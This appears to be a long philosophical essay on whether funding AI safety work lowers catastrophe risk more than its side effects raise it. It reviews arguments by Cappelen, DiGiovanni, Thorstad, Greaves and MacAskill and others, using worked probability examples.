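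Another reply is that we could limit the damage when a failure happens, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to release. They doubt that such measures would contain a final catastrophe, for much the same reasons as before. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the harm they do. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so climbing with them might be a very good idea.

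The remaining replies are about whether to focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but is obviously right because it saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they think AI is a less clear case because we cannot be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do. A superintelligent system might ignore us. An early disaster might also make people careful enough to prevent a later one.

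### When postponing failure is worthwhile

These answers show that perfect safety is out of reach and that small risks add up over a long enough period, but not that failure is certain within any particular period or that safety measures can only postpone it. Even if safeguards can never be perfect, they could still become much more reliable than they are now.

The argument also depends on what happens after an early failure. Let *E* be the probability that AI eventually causes a catastrophe if the first failure comes early. Let *L* be the probability if a safety measure postpones the first failure and nobody makes good use of the extra time. Finally, let *r* be the proportion by which good use of that time reduces *L*. The safety measure then lowers the risk of catastrophe if

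(1 − *r*)*L* < *E*

Suppose *L* is 10%. If an early accident would frighten governments into a lasting ban on dangerous AI, *E* might be only 1%, and the measure would be worthwhile only if the extra time removed more than 90% of the later risk. If an early accident would change little, *E* might be 8%, and removing a little over 20% would be enough. In the climber story, *E* seems tiny because we imagine that she breaks an ankle and gives up climbing. If she would be climbing again the next week, refusing her the chalk would do much less good.

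In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) give a reason to think that *E* could be low. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts AI development, and a later system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research in time. They call this a "hidden opportunity cost" of preventing accidents, but they say its size is hard to estimate and do not conclude that we should let any particular accident happen. They recommend finding ways to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban.

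The historical evidence is mixed on whether accidents end a technology. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. A small accident might also not be enough to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues consider the possibility that only a serious failure would stop AI development for good. They call this idea somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

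Two of the three philosophers behind the climber argument also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*. In that paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, governments ban it, its goals are compatible with human survival, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Their estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from about two in three to one in ten thousand, depending on how likely each of these is. These estimates are consistent with the first premise of the climber argument, since a failure that kills 10,000 people need not lead to extinction. But they also mean that safety work could still change the probability of catastrophe substantially.

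Extra time is also valuable if researchers use it to understand existing systems, or if governments use it to prepare for the next ones. And some safety measures don't help AI become more powerful. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, one reader thought the paper's argument did threaten their own proposed alignment methods. Another objected that it ignored the main measure some safety advocates want, a pause or halt in AI development. A pause that held would keep AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise would be false for it.

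### Possible harms and equal harms

The harms on a list may all be possible and still be smaller than the benefit. Kirk-Giannini makes this point in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* against the philosopher Inchul Yum, who argued in 2024 that progress on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) probably does more harm than good. Yum worried that aligned systems are easier for malicious people to control. He listed good outcomes of these systems, such as better cancer detection, and bad ones, such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, and judged that the bad outweighed the good.

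Kirk-Giannini has two objections. The first is that most of the outcomes on the list would probably occur with or without progress on alignment, because they depend on advances in AI that he expects anyway. An assessment of alignment work should therefore count only the difference that the work makes to the probability and value of each outcome. The second is that the list is incomplete, because Yum left out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. Kirk-Giannini has a stake in the dispute, since Yum was criticising a strategy he helped develop, and he agrees that there may be difficult trade-offs between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. But his objections hold for any safety project. If a grant leads to a discovery that engineers would have made a month later anyway, *s* includes only the effects of getting that discovery a month early.

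Friederich's examples do not meet this standard. He identifies plausible routes to harm but does not estimate how much harm each adds, and he does not survey past attempts to reduce existential risk to see how many backfired. His evidence therefore does not show that such attempts are "prone to backfiring". It does support the weaker claim that a donor who gives up on bednets because of complex cluelessness will not automatically escape it by funding long-term projects. This is a strong objection to Greaves's advice to "go longtermist" in response to cluelessness, but it does not establish that *s* is as large as *d*.

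He himself writes that if humanity really does face unusually high risks, there are plausibly excellent ways to do good by reducing them. He also allows that there may be "no regrets" actions, whose benefits do not come with this kind of uncertainty, though he finds it surprisingly hard to think of promising ones. In his account, the reasons on the two sides need not balance exactly. A person may tentatively expect one option to be better and still find the reasons hard to weigh, a state that Friederich suggests calling "complex uncertainty". A donor in that state could believe that *d* is probably larger than *s* and be ready to change that view after learning a little more.

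## The view that nobody can say which is larger

Friederich allows that a donor may tentatively believe that *d* is larger than *s*. Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that even this tentative belief is unjustified. He argued this in June 2025 in a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about using evidence and argument to do the most good. In one of them, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025), he applied the argument to AI safety work and concluded that nobody is in a position to call it better than doing nothing, worse, or exactly as good.

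DiGiovanni addresses his argument to impartial altruists, people who give moral weight to all the consequences of their actions, however distant. The argument starts from unawareness, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as one more kind of uncertainty that a rational agent can include in the calculation. DiGiovanni replies that an agent can trade one outcome off against another only after describing both in some detail, and that nobody can describe the outcomes that matter most to an impartial altruist in that much detail.

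### Three premises

DiGiovanni's summary of June 2026 reduces the argument to three premises:

1. *Normative.* To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that it has the better total consequences.
2. *Conceptual.* If a person's picture of the consequences is coarse enough, there is no reason to expect either action to have the better consequences, or to expect them to be equally good.
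3. *Empirical.* Our picture of the consequences is that coarse for any two actions we might compare.

It follows that no impartial preference is justified, including the preference for funding AI safety research over leaving it unfunded.

The normative premise requires a reason to think that an idealised version of oneself, with the same evidence but much better reasoning, would give one action the higher expected value. It does not require anyone to calculate that value. A rule of thumb such as "try to prevent disasters" can provide such a reason, but only if there is some reason to think that following the rule leads to better consequences overall.

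The conceptual premise depends on what counts as coarse enough. DiGiovanni says a comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. The empirical premise is about what we currently know, and he thinks it could stop being true. Much more evidence and better theories might let people compare some actions, though he expects this to be very hard.

DiGiovanni holds that a donor may still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to look after family and friends, and that these reasons do not depend on the total consequences. He also says he feels relatively confused about the normative premise and about the part of the conceptual premise that rules out acting on a best guess, so he expects the most useful criticism to address these.

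### An expected value that is a set

The donor in the first section had a representor with two members, which assigned different probabilities to a grant speeding up AI development. DiGiovanni uses the same kind of set, but its members can also differ on what the outcomes are. He calls the result an "unawareness-inclusive expected value" and constructs it in four steps.

The first step is to list the outcomes one can think of, such as "a misaligned AI takes over", and add a catch-all for everything else. The second is to divide each outcome into more specific versions. In one version of the takeover, the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves 1% of the reachable universe to humans. The third is to give each version a value and collect every probability distribution over the versions that seems no more arbitrary than the others. One distribution might give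 the paperclip version 80% and the other version 20%, while another reverses these figures. The fourth is to calculate the action's expected value under each distribution.

Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the future with some room for humans is worth 10. A takeover is then worth 2 on one distribution and 8 on the other. An action that replaces the takeover with an outcome worth 5 gains 3 on one distribution and loses 3 on the other. DiGiovanni compares actions by the unanimity rule, so neither this action nor inaction is better. He rejects averaging the two results because any choice of weights would also be arbitrary.

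He gives two reasons to expect the set to be wide. First, the outcomes people have thought of may be a biased sample. People who like to act may think more readily of ways their projects could help, and what occurs to anyone depends on the conversations they have had and what they have read. When someone discovers a new way for a project to backfire, it is unclear how much this should change their view of the possibilities they have not discovered. Second, breaking outcomes into finer categories soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, each covering a great variety of possible worlds.

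Under the unanimity rule, doubts about one project can also spread to another. Suppose a grant would by itself lower the risk of catastrophe by three in a million on every distribution, but would end a second project by hiring away its researcher. The second project does harm on most distributions, but on one it would have lowered the risk by five in a million. On that distribution, the grant raises the risk by two in a million overall, so under the rule it is no longer better than doing nothing. These figures are invented, but DiGiovanni describes the effect in general terms. It matters for AI safety because the field has few trained people, and a new grant often pays someone who would otherwise have worked on something else.

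### Two requirements

DiGiovanni sets two requirements for an intervention to count as doing good overall, which he calls outcome robustness and implementation robustness. He credits this framework to Anni Leskelä.

Outcome robustness means that the change an intervention aims for would be good if it happened. He doubts that preventing an AI takeover meets this requirement. A future in which humans settle space might be worse than one in which AI systems do, depending on the values of each. Anyone who accepts that preventing an AI catastrophe is good has already answered this doubt, and the doubt does not affect whether *d* exceeds *s*.

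Implementation robustness means that an intervention moves its target in the intended direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Safety research could fail this test by making AI companies complacent, which would make a takeover more likely. It could also intensify competition between countries, raising the chance of a great-power war fought with new weapons of mass destruction. Either effect would count towards *s* if it made a catastrophe more likely.

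### Four kinds of future

DiGiovanni uses a numerical example about AI control, a branch of technical safety research, to show how an intervention's overall value can switch between positive and negative. He sorts possible futures into four kinds. In three of them, one group permanently fixes the values that will guide civilisation and then begins to settle space. That group is either AI systems that have disempowered humanity, relatively benevolent humans, or relatively malevolent humans. The fourth kind covers all other futures, including those in which human civilisation destroys itself.

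The work does good if it shifts probability towards better futures. Its net effect is the sum, over the four kinds, of the change in each one's probability multiplied by its value. DiGiovanni gives these ranges:

| Kind of future | Change in its probability | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
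| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He then picks pairs of cases from within the ranges. One pair changes the sign by making a future under benevolent humans worth less than a takeover, which is a failure of outcome robustness. The other two pairs are about side effects:

| Case | AI takeover | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover becomes less likely | −0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 | −0.010 | +0.0005 |
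| Takeover becomes more likely | +0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 | −0.020 | −0.0045 |
| Only benevolent humans gain | −0.002 | +0.0020 | 0 | 0 | +0.0010 |
| Other futures gain too | −0.002 | +0.0004 | 0 | +0.0016 | −0.0003 |

In the top two cases, a takeover is worth 0, a future under benevolent humans 0.6, one under malevolent humans −0.1 and other futures 0.5. The calculation when takeover becomes less likely is

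0 + (0.010 × 0.6) + (0.005 × −0.1) + (−0.010 × 0.5) = 0.0060 − 0.0005 − 0.0050 = +0.0005

and when it becomes more likely,

0 + (0.010 × 0.6) + (0.005 × −0.1) + (−0.020 × 0.5) = 0.0060 − 0.0005 − 0.0100 = −0.0045

A takeover is worth 0, so it contributes nothing in either case, and the two kinds of human rule contribute the same amount in both. The whole difference comes from the "other" futures, which lose an extra 0.01 of probability at a value of 0.5. This lowers the total value by 0.005. The result therefore depends on how good those futures would have been. If they were worth less than 0.275, the net effect would be positive even though a takeover had become more likely.

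In the bottom two cases, a takeover is worth 0.1, a future under benevolent humans 0.6, one under malevolent humans −0.5 and other futures −0.2. When only benevolent humans gain,

(−0.002 × 0.1) + (0.002 × 0.6) = −0.0002 + 0.0012 = +0.0010

and when other futures gain too,

(−0.002 × 0.1) + (0.0004 × 0.6) + (0.0016 × −0.2) = −0.00020 + 0.00024 − 0.00032 = −0.00028

which rounds to −0.0003.

These sums measure the value of the future, while *d* and *s* measure the probability of catastrophe, and the value can fall even when the probability of catastrophe falls too. When other futures also gain probability, the chance of a takeover falls by 0.002. Even if all the probability that moves to "other" futures went to human extinction, the chance of extinction would rise by only 0.0016, so the total chance of catastrophe would still fall by 0.0004. The net effect on value is negative only because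 DiGiovanni assigns the other futures a lower value than a takeover. If they had the same value, 0.1, the net effect would be +0.0002. This case therefore gives no reason to think that *s* exceeds *d*.

In the case where takeover becomes more likely, *s* exceeds *d* unless more than a quarter of the displaced futures would have ended in extinction anyway. But DiGiovanni only stipulates that the work may raise the chance of a takeover by as much as 0.01, then calculates what would follow.

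He acknowledges that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air". A single research project is unlikely to come near a shift of 0.02, which is 2,000 times the one in 100,000 that Greaves and MacAskill expect from a billion dollars. The size does not undermine his point, though, because dividing every probability change by 2,000 would shrink the net effects without changing their signs. His point depends on whether the range for takeover should extend above zero at all.

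### Which harms belong in the set

A donor cannot call safety work beneficial if even one probability distribution in the set implies that it isn't, so the conclusion depends heavily on which distributions belong in the set. Greaves and MacAskill rule out those on which the work does almost no good. DiGiovanni replies that this greatly understates how easily the work could backfire.

In a discussion that the forum published as Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026), in *AMA*, a reader asked DiGiovanni whether the set should contain every distribution that the evidence does not exclude, or only those that some positive reason supports. He accepted neither standard exactly. He suggested setting probabilities as someone with precise credences would and, where the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all.

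This makes the disagreement with Greaves and MacAskill hard to settle in the abstract, because people differ about what seems arbitrary. DiGiovanni justifies the top of his range by citing three more definite kinds of harm. Research on AI control might speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from better ways of reducing the risk. A donor can look for evidence on each. For example, if a grant turned out to have almost no effect on AI capabilities, it would no longer be arbitrary to exclude a distribution on which the grant sped them up a lot.

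DiGiovanni also thinks altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what they were doing, and that they should expect to discover more. When Ben West asked him for the clearest example in the same discussion, he suggested campaigns to persuade people to eat less beef. People who give up beef may eat more chicken instead, and since chickens are much smaller, more animals may suffer.

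West was not persuaded that this was a case of unawareness, because he remembered reading about the problem in a post from 2007. He made a similar objection to another of DiGiovanni's examples, early efforts to warn people about advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. By 2015, someone had told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was doing more harm than good for this reason. West thought people had considered the risk but misjudged its size. DiGiovanni replied that they had seen it only in outline and gave it too little weight because they had not pictured the specific ways it could happen.

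They may both be right, but the difference matters to a donor because people can study a side effect they have underestimated, but not one that nobody has imagined. The most prominent side effects of safety work are of the first kind. Researchers have argued about capability spillovers for years, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire asks about them. West's examples are therefore more a reason to distrust past estimates of *s* and collect better evidence than a reason to think no estimate is possible.

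### Whether near-term evidence still counts

In August 2026 the EA Forum held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), and *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026) collects a selection of them. The judges were DiGiovanni, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in his case for wide sets. They saw promise in several entries but reported that their minds had "not been significantly changed", and they did not award a further prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one judge had written it and another had helped to develop it.

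The philosopher Marc Moffett, one of the entrants, argued that ignorance of later effects does not make evidence about earlier ones irrelevant. Let *N* be the near-term value of an action and *D* the value of everything that follows, so that its total value is

*T* = *N* + *D*

DiGiovanni's argument requires that evidence favouring one action over another on *N* is no evidence about which is better on *T*. Moffett replied that being unaware of most of what *D* contains is not enough to show this. The evidence would also have to give no indication of whether *D* tends to reverse the order, and for some kinds of action it does give an indication. The benefits of education, for example, tend to persist, because someone who learns to read can learn other things more easily, and educated people are better at noticing and correcting mistakes. Later effects also depend on other people's decisions,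 and even selfish people try to avoid disasters that would harm them or their families.

A commenter objected that education may help people who want to speed up AI as much as it helps safety researchers. Safety work has the same problem, because people at AI companies who want to survive can still use a safety method to build stronger products. Moffett shows that a near-term benefit can be evidence of a total benefit, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the particular research is likely to be used.

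An older criticism, which DiGiovanni attributes to Lewis, draws on the record of forecasters. People predict difficult geopolitical events better than chance, and Lewis thinks judgements about which actions do good involve similar challenges. On this view, a donor should follow those judgements if they are even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that the forecasting record is some evidence, but says it is unclear how to weigh it against the biases in what people happen to think of and the complexity of what they are trying to predict. He thinks a donor needs the overall balance of reasons to favour one side, and that this balance is indeterminate.

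### Refusing the demand

Other critics deny that a donor has to meet DiGiovanni's standard. Nicholaos Jones, another philosopher who entered the competition, pointed out that "impartial" has several respectable meanings. A judge is impartial if she is competent, diligent and free from bias, even if she doesn't consider every possible consequence of her ruling. By this standard, a donor could fairly and carefully compare the consequences she knows about and reach a justified impartial preference.

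In his summary, DiGiovanni replies to arguments of this kind. He says that if an action is meant to improve the world as a whole, its consequences for the world as a whole have to justify it, and that appealing to some other standard changes the subject. Jones may well be right about how people use the word "impartial", but a donor who has fairly assessed the consequences she knows about may still have made a catastrophe more likely through one she left out. Her fairness would excuse the mistake, but it would not make *d* larger than *s*.

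Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, argued on pragmatic grounds for assuming that DiGiovanni is wrong. If DiGiovanni is right, there is no good reason to choose one action over another, so nothing is lost by making this assumption. Crisford acknowledged that DiGiovanni had anticipated this reply. If there are other kinds of reasons, such as honesty and compassion, then an impartial altruist who accepts DiGiovanni's argument should follow those, and would lose something by ignoring the argument. The pragmatic reply is also only a reason to act as if *d* exceeded *s*, and is not evidence that it does.

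### Choosing between options that nobody can rank

In the winning entry, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), Thornley accepts sets of expected values and the unanimity rule but argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion still doesn't follow. Clifton explains in the competition results that some options are not the best on any distribution in the set. Under standard assumptions, some way of choosing at random among the other options has a higher expected value than such an option on every distribution, so the unanimity rule favours the random choice.

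Suppose a donor can fund a technical project, fund a policy project or do nothing, and has two distributions in mind. The invented figures below are reductions in the probability of catastrophe, in millionths:

| Option | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the technical project | 4 | −2 |
| Fund the policy project | −2 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the two projects | 1 | 1 |

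Neither project is better than doing nothing, because each raises the risk on one of the two probability distributions. But choosing between them by coin toss lowers the risk by one in a million on both distributions, so it is better than doing nothing. Someone can therefore be clueless about every single project and still be justified in preferring one course of action to another.

Applying this to real decisions is harder, since nobody can write out the full set of distributions. Thornley proposed a test for identifying options that are never the best, but in the comments under his essay he accepted that it "doesn't actually work to rule out actions". Clifton adds that discarding such options can still leave some that are best on one distribution and terrible on another. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution, while leaving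 to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best on another. Clifton thinks that being best on some distribution should not be enough to override other moral considerations.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the unanimity rule with a matter of degree. Under unanimity, an action can go from clearly better to not better at all because a single distribution changes. One of his formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Suppose we apply it to DiGiovanni's own range for the chance of takeover, which runs from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.01. The midpoint is a fall of 0.005 and the half-width is 0.015. Doing nothing has a midpoint and half-width of zero, so the work is better at preventing a takeover to a degree of

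0.005 ÷ 0.015 = 1/3

On this measure, even a range that DiGiovanni chose to illustrate cluelessness leans towards *d* being larger than *s*. He could answer that he might just as easily have chosen a range from −0.01 to +0.02, which leans equally far the other way. Clifton objected similarly to the proposal, saying that in practice the boundaries of the set are hopelessly fuzzy. A graded rule is useful only where evidence helps determine the ends of the range.

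### Whether the argument proves too much

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has raised the more general problem that people make important decisions all the time without precisely modeling the consequences or thinking of everything that might happen. In an exchange with DiGiovanni, he gave the example of someone in the 1700s deciding whether to emigrate to America. If unawareness makes every comparison arbitrary, it seems that this person could have had no good reason to go or to stay, which is hard to believe.

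DiGiovanni replies that it matters how coarsely people understand the consequences of their actions. In ordinary life, people know roughly how their actions work, and they or others have succeeded in similar situations before, so the details they are missing would seldom change their decision. Someone trying to improve the whole future has neither advantage. The emigrant might have had good grounds for a plan covering the next few years but not for one covering the next few centuries.

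This is a reasonable answer to Ngo, but it also limits what the argument shows about AI safety. DiGiovanni's case for extreme coarseness draws heavily on questions about the far future, including contact with alien civilisations and whether humans or AIs would rule the galaxy better. Those questions affect how good it would be to prevent a catastrophe. Whether a grant makes a catastrophe more or less likely is a smaller question, and if the danger is greatest in the next decade or two, it is closer in scale to the emigrant's plans than to questions about the far future.

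DiGiovanni would not consider the smaller question easy. Nobody has experience of shaping the values of a superintelligent system, and safety research has complicated effects on competition between companies and countries. He has also said that better forecasts a few years ahead would not rescue impartial altruism, because short-range forecasting skill may not carry over to the far future with enough precision. But a donor who only wants to know whether a grant lowers the risk over the next ten or twenty years needs much less of that skill to carry over. She can also check some intermediate steps as they happen, such as whether companies adopt the method the grant funded, whether it is used in more capable systems, and where its developers go to work.

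## Do high stakes favour the direct effect?

An AI catastrophe could prevent an enormous number of future people from ever existing, and Greaves and MacAskill's case for safety work depends on that number being large. These high stakes don't settle whether the direct effect outweighs the side effects, because the side effects may also make a catastrophe more likely. If 10¹⁴ future lives depend on avoiding a catastrophe, then a little extra AI progress or some undeserved good publicity for an AI company puts those same lives at risk if it raises the chance of one.

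Let *V* be the value that a catastrophe would destroy, measured in lives, and let *O* be the value of all the project's effects that don't change the chance of a catastrophe. The expected value of a safety project is then

*V* × (*d* − *s*) + *O*

where *s* is still the sum of the probability shifts from all the side effects. *V* multiplies both *d* and *s*, so when *V* is larger, the benefit and the harm grow in proportion. If *O* is small enough to ignore, the project does good when *d* is larger than *s* and harm when it is smaller, whatever the size of *V*.

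Suppose *V* is 10¹⁴ future lives and a billion-dollar project lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate. The direct effect would save a billion lives in expectation, so the project would be well worth funding even if it caused a million deaths in some ordinary way. But if its side effects raised the probability of catastrophe by 2 in 100,000, the expected loss from them would be two billion lives, and the project would do a net harm of about a billion. If *V* were 10²⁴, the net harm would be 10¹⁹ lives.

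### What high stakes can outweigh

Side effects fall into three classes, and high stakes outweigh only one of them.

Some side effects change the chance of the same catastrophe. The philosopher Thorstad gives the example of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *The scope of longtermism*. Effective altruists put at least $30 million and many hours of work into OpenAI, hoping to steer the industry towards safety. Thorstad thinks they may turn out to have funded a company that develops dangerous AI systems. Any such harm belongs in *s*, so *V* multiplies it.

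Other side effects change the chance of a different outcome of comparable and lasting importance, such as a great-power war or a permanent dictatorship. For example, Thorstad notes that longtermists lobbied for limits on exports of computer chips from the United States to China, which may have worsened relations between the two countries. If a project raises the probability of such an outcome by *w*, and the outcome would destroy a fraction *k* of *V*, the expected value becomes

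*V* × (*d* − *s* − *kw*) + *O*

*V* still does not affect the sign of the part in brackets. If a war would kill a tenth as many people as an AI catastrophe, raising the probability of the war by 10 in 100,000 would cancel out a direct effect of 1 in 100,000.

The remaining side effects are ordinary and fade. For instance, a researcher who joins the project might otherwise have worked on a vaccine. These effects belong in *O*, and they are the only side effects a large enough *V* can outweigh.

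It is not always obvious which effects fade. Thorstad cites economists' studies which found that, about half a century after American bombing, the hardest-hit areas of Japan and Vietnam did not differ significantly from the least-affected areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Possible exceptions include the African slave trade, which may have permanently reduced trust in the regions it hit hardest, but Thorstad concludes that most actions make no large and lasting difference.

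This suggests that much of the social and economic side effects of safety work belong in *O*. But a temporary effect can change the chance of a catastrophe if it is present at the wrong time. An AI company's undeserved reputation for safety might last only five years, but that would be long enough to matter if the company released a dangerous system in the third year.

### When the stakes are smaller

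Thorstad calls an option "swamping" if its expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of any option. In the formula, safety work is swamping if *V* × (*d* − *s*) is positive and larger than any of those short-term effects. A donor therefore has to know that *d* is larger than *s* before asking whether safety work is swamping.

Even then, the answer may be no, because *V* may be much smaller than longtermists suppose. In a separate paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that preventing one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to all the others. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries, and the estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth falls to 4 × 10¹⁰. At 1% per century, the estimate falls to 10¹². Population trends could lower it further.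 On one projection Thorstad cites, birth rates stay below replacement and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

The table applies the figures from the earlier example to different values of *V*.

| Future lives at stake | Direct effect of 1 in 100,000 | After an ordinary harm of 1 million lives | After a further side effect of 2 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | +10¹⁹ | about +10¹⁹ | about −10¹⁹ |
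| 10¹⁴ | +1 billion | +999 million | −1.001 billion |
| 10¹² | +10 million | +9 million | −11 million |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ | +400,000 | −600,000 | −1.4 million |

The ordinary harm makes the project harmful only in the bottom row, but the side effect on catastrophe risk makes it harmful in every row. Counting the eight billion people alive today would not change any sign.

Lower stakes also make the second class of side effect more important. If few people will ever be born, a war or famine that permanently shrinks the population eliminates a larger share of all future lives. Thorstad reports that, on standard population models, such shocks may lead to a hundredth or even a tenth as many lost lives as extinction. If humanity instead settles the galaxy, a war from which it recovers within a century matters far less by comparison, unless the war changes who controls the future.

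Thorstad thinks these corrections cast doubt on longtermists' hope that work on existential risk would escape cluelessness. If earlier models left out several factors that change the value of the work by orders of magnitude, there are probably others that nobody has included yet. He leaves readers to judge how uncertain this should make them.

This uncertainty about *V* matters little for the comparison between *d* and *s*. A donor who can't tell whether 10¹² or 10²⁴ lives are at stake can still conclude that a project does good if *d* is clearly larger than *s* and the ordinary harms are small. Thorstad's lesson is more troubling when applied to the probability shifts *d* and *s*, because omitting a factor from either estimate can change the sign of the net effect.

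### A smaller margin for error

Ordinary benefits can protect a donor against mistakes about catastrophe risk, but the protection shrinks as *V* grows. Suppose a safety project will certainly save 10,000 lives in ordinary ways, perhaps because hospitals use its methods to catch errors in medical software. The project still does good overall if *s* exceeds *d* by less than 10,000 divided by *V*. That margin is one in four million when *V* is 4 × 10¹⁰, one in ten billion when *V* is 10¹⁴, and one in 10²⁰ when *V* is 10²⁴. Nobody can estimate the effect of a research grant that precisely, so at high stakes the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the donor has judged *d* and *s* correctly.

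When *V* is larger, an error of the same size in these estimates matters more. If a donor overestimates *d* − *s* by one in a million, she overestimates the project's value by 100 million lives when *V* is 10¹⁴ and by 10¹⁸ lives when *V* is 10²⁴. A larger *V* doesn't make the estimates less accurate, or change how big an error it takes to mistake a harmful project for a helpful one.

### Bednets change the risk too

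A defender of safety work can object that all this is true of every action. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik, 2013) illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation about seat belts, in which each new consideration reverses the verdict. Seat belts save lives, but the survivors eat meat, which harms animals. Safer cars may also mean more car parks, which leave less land for wild animals whose lives Tomasik thinks are full of suffering. More driving means more greenhouse gases, which could destabilise world politics and affect the far future.

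Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe a more systematic version, the "many levers" argument. Economic growth, population size, education and norms of tolerance probably all make some difference to the far future, for better or worse, and nearly everything people do affects at least one of them. Even buying an expensive breakfast leaves slightly less to save, which slightly lowers expected growth. If the future is big enough, these tiny effects could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, partly because estimates of the stakes vary so widely.

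The same reasoning applies to bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. When *V* is 10¹⁴, a $4,000 donation does net harm if it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 10¹⁴. No one can rule that out by studying malaria. *Are GiveWell top charities too speculative*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore concludes that a donor who buys bednets can be no more confident of doing good overall than one who supports AI safety research.

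Tomasik argues that even infinite stakes would not favour a project aimed directly at them, because everything else people do also affects the outcome. In another essay, Tomasik suggests that many charities differ in expected effectiveness by a factor of only 10 to 100, and that some do harm. This is a good reason to doubt that safety work is astronomically better than everything else, but a donor can't use it to judge whether a particular safety project does good.

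### Is a known route enough?

The objection shows that donors can't avoid the problem by choosing bednets. To show that donors should choose safety work, defenders of that work can add that it at least has a known main way of lowering the risk.

The known route gives safety work an advantage. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $4,000 spent on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by four in 10¹¹. To cancel out this benefit, the side effects would have to be 4,000 times as large as those that would cancel out the benefit of spending the same sum on bednets. But they may well be that large, because safety researchers work much closer to AI development than people who hand out bednets. That closeness makes both a large *d* and a large *s* possible.

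Even when an intervention's direct effect is very well understood, it can be unclear whether the intervention does more good than harm. Thorstad's best case for longtermism is the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for large asteroids that might hit the Earth. Scientists know how often such asteroids strike and can calculate their paths far in advance. According to the figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the survey cost $71 million and lowered the risk of extinction by about one in three billion. But Thorstad notes an objection, that detecting asteroids leads to research on deflecting them, and that this technology is more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. A device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If the survey raised the risk of a catastrophe caused this way by more than one in three billion, it did more harm than good. To be confident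 in the survey, a person has to judge that such misuse is extremely unlikely, which astronomy does little to establish.

A defender could answer that people should give less weight to speculative side effects than to a well-understood direct effect. Greaves and Tarsney offer some support for this. They suggest that we should perhaps start out fairly confident that any given choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and change our minds very little in response to weak evidence. This would explain why we don't need to worry about the long-term effects of everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast. But the same reasoning applies to direct effects, so it favours safety work only if the evidence for the direct effect is stronger than the evidence for the side effects.

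A model that Thorstad takes from the economists Gabaix and Laibson makes this precise. A forecaster begins by expecting an effect of zero and then receives a noisy estimate. She should believe only a fraction *D* of that estimate:

*D* = 1 ÷ (1 + noise variance ÷ prior variance)

The noise variance measures how unreliable the estimate is, and the prior variance measures how widely she expected the true effect to vary. If the two are equal, she should give the estimate a weight of one half. If the noise variance is four times as large, she should give it a weight of one fifth.

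Suppose a donor's raw estimates are 3 in a million for *d* and 5 in a million for *s*. If both are equally noisy, she discounts them equally and *s* remains larger. But if the direct effect works by a known route, that could justify a smaller discount for *d*. If she should cut *d* to half its raw value and *s* to a fifth, they become 1.5 and 1 in a million, so she should fund the project.

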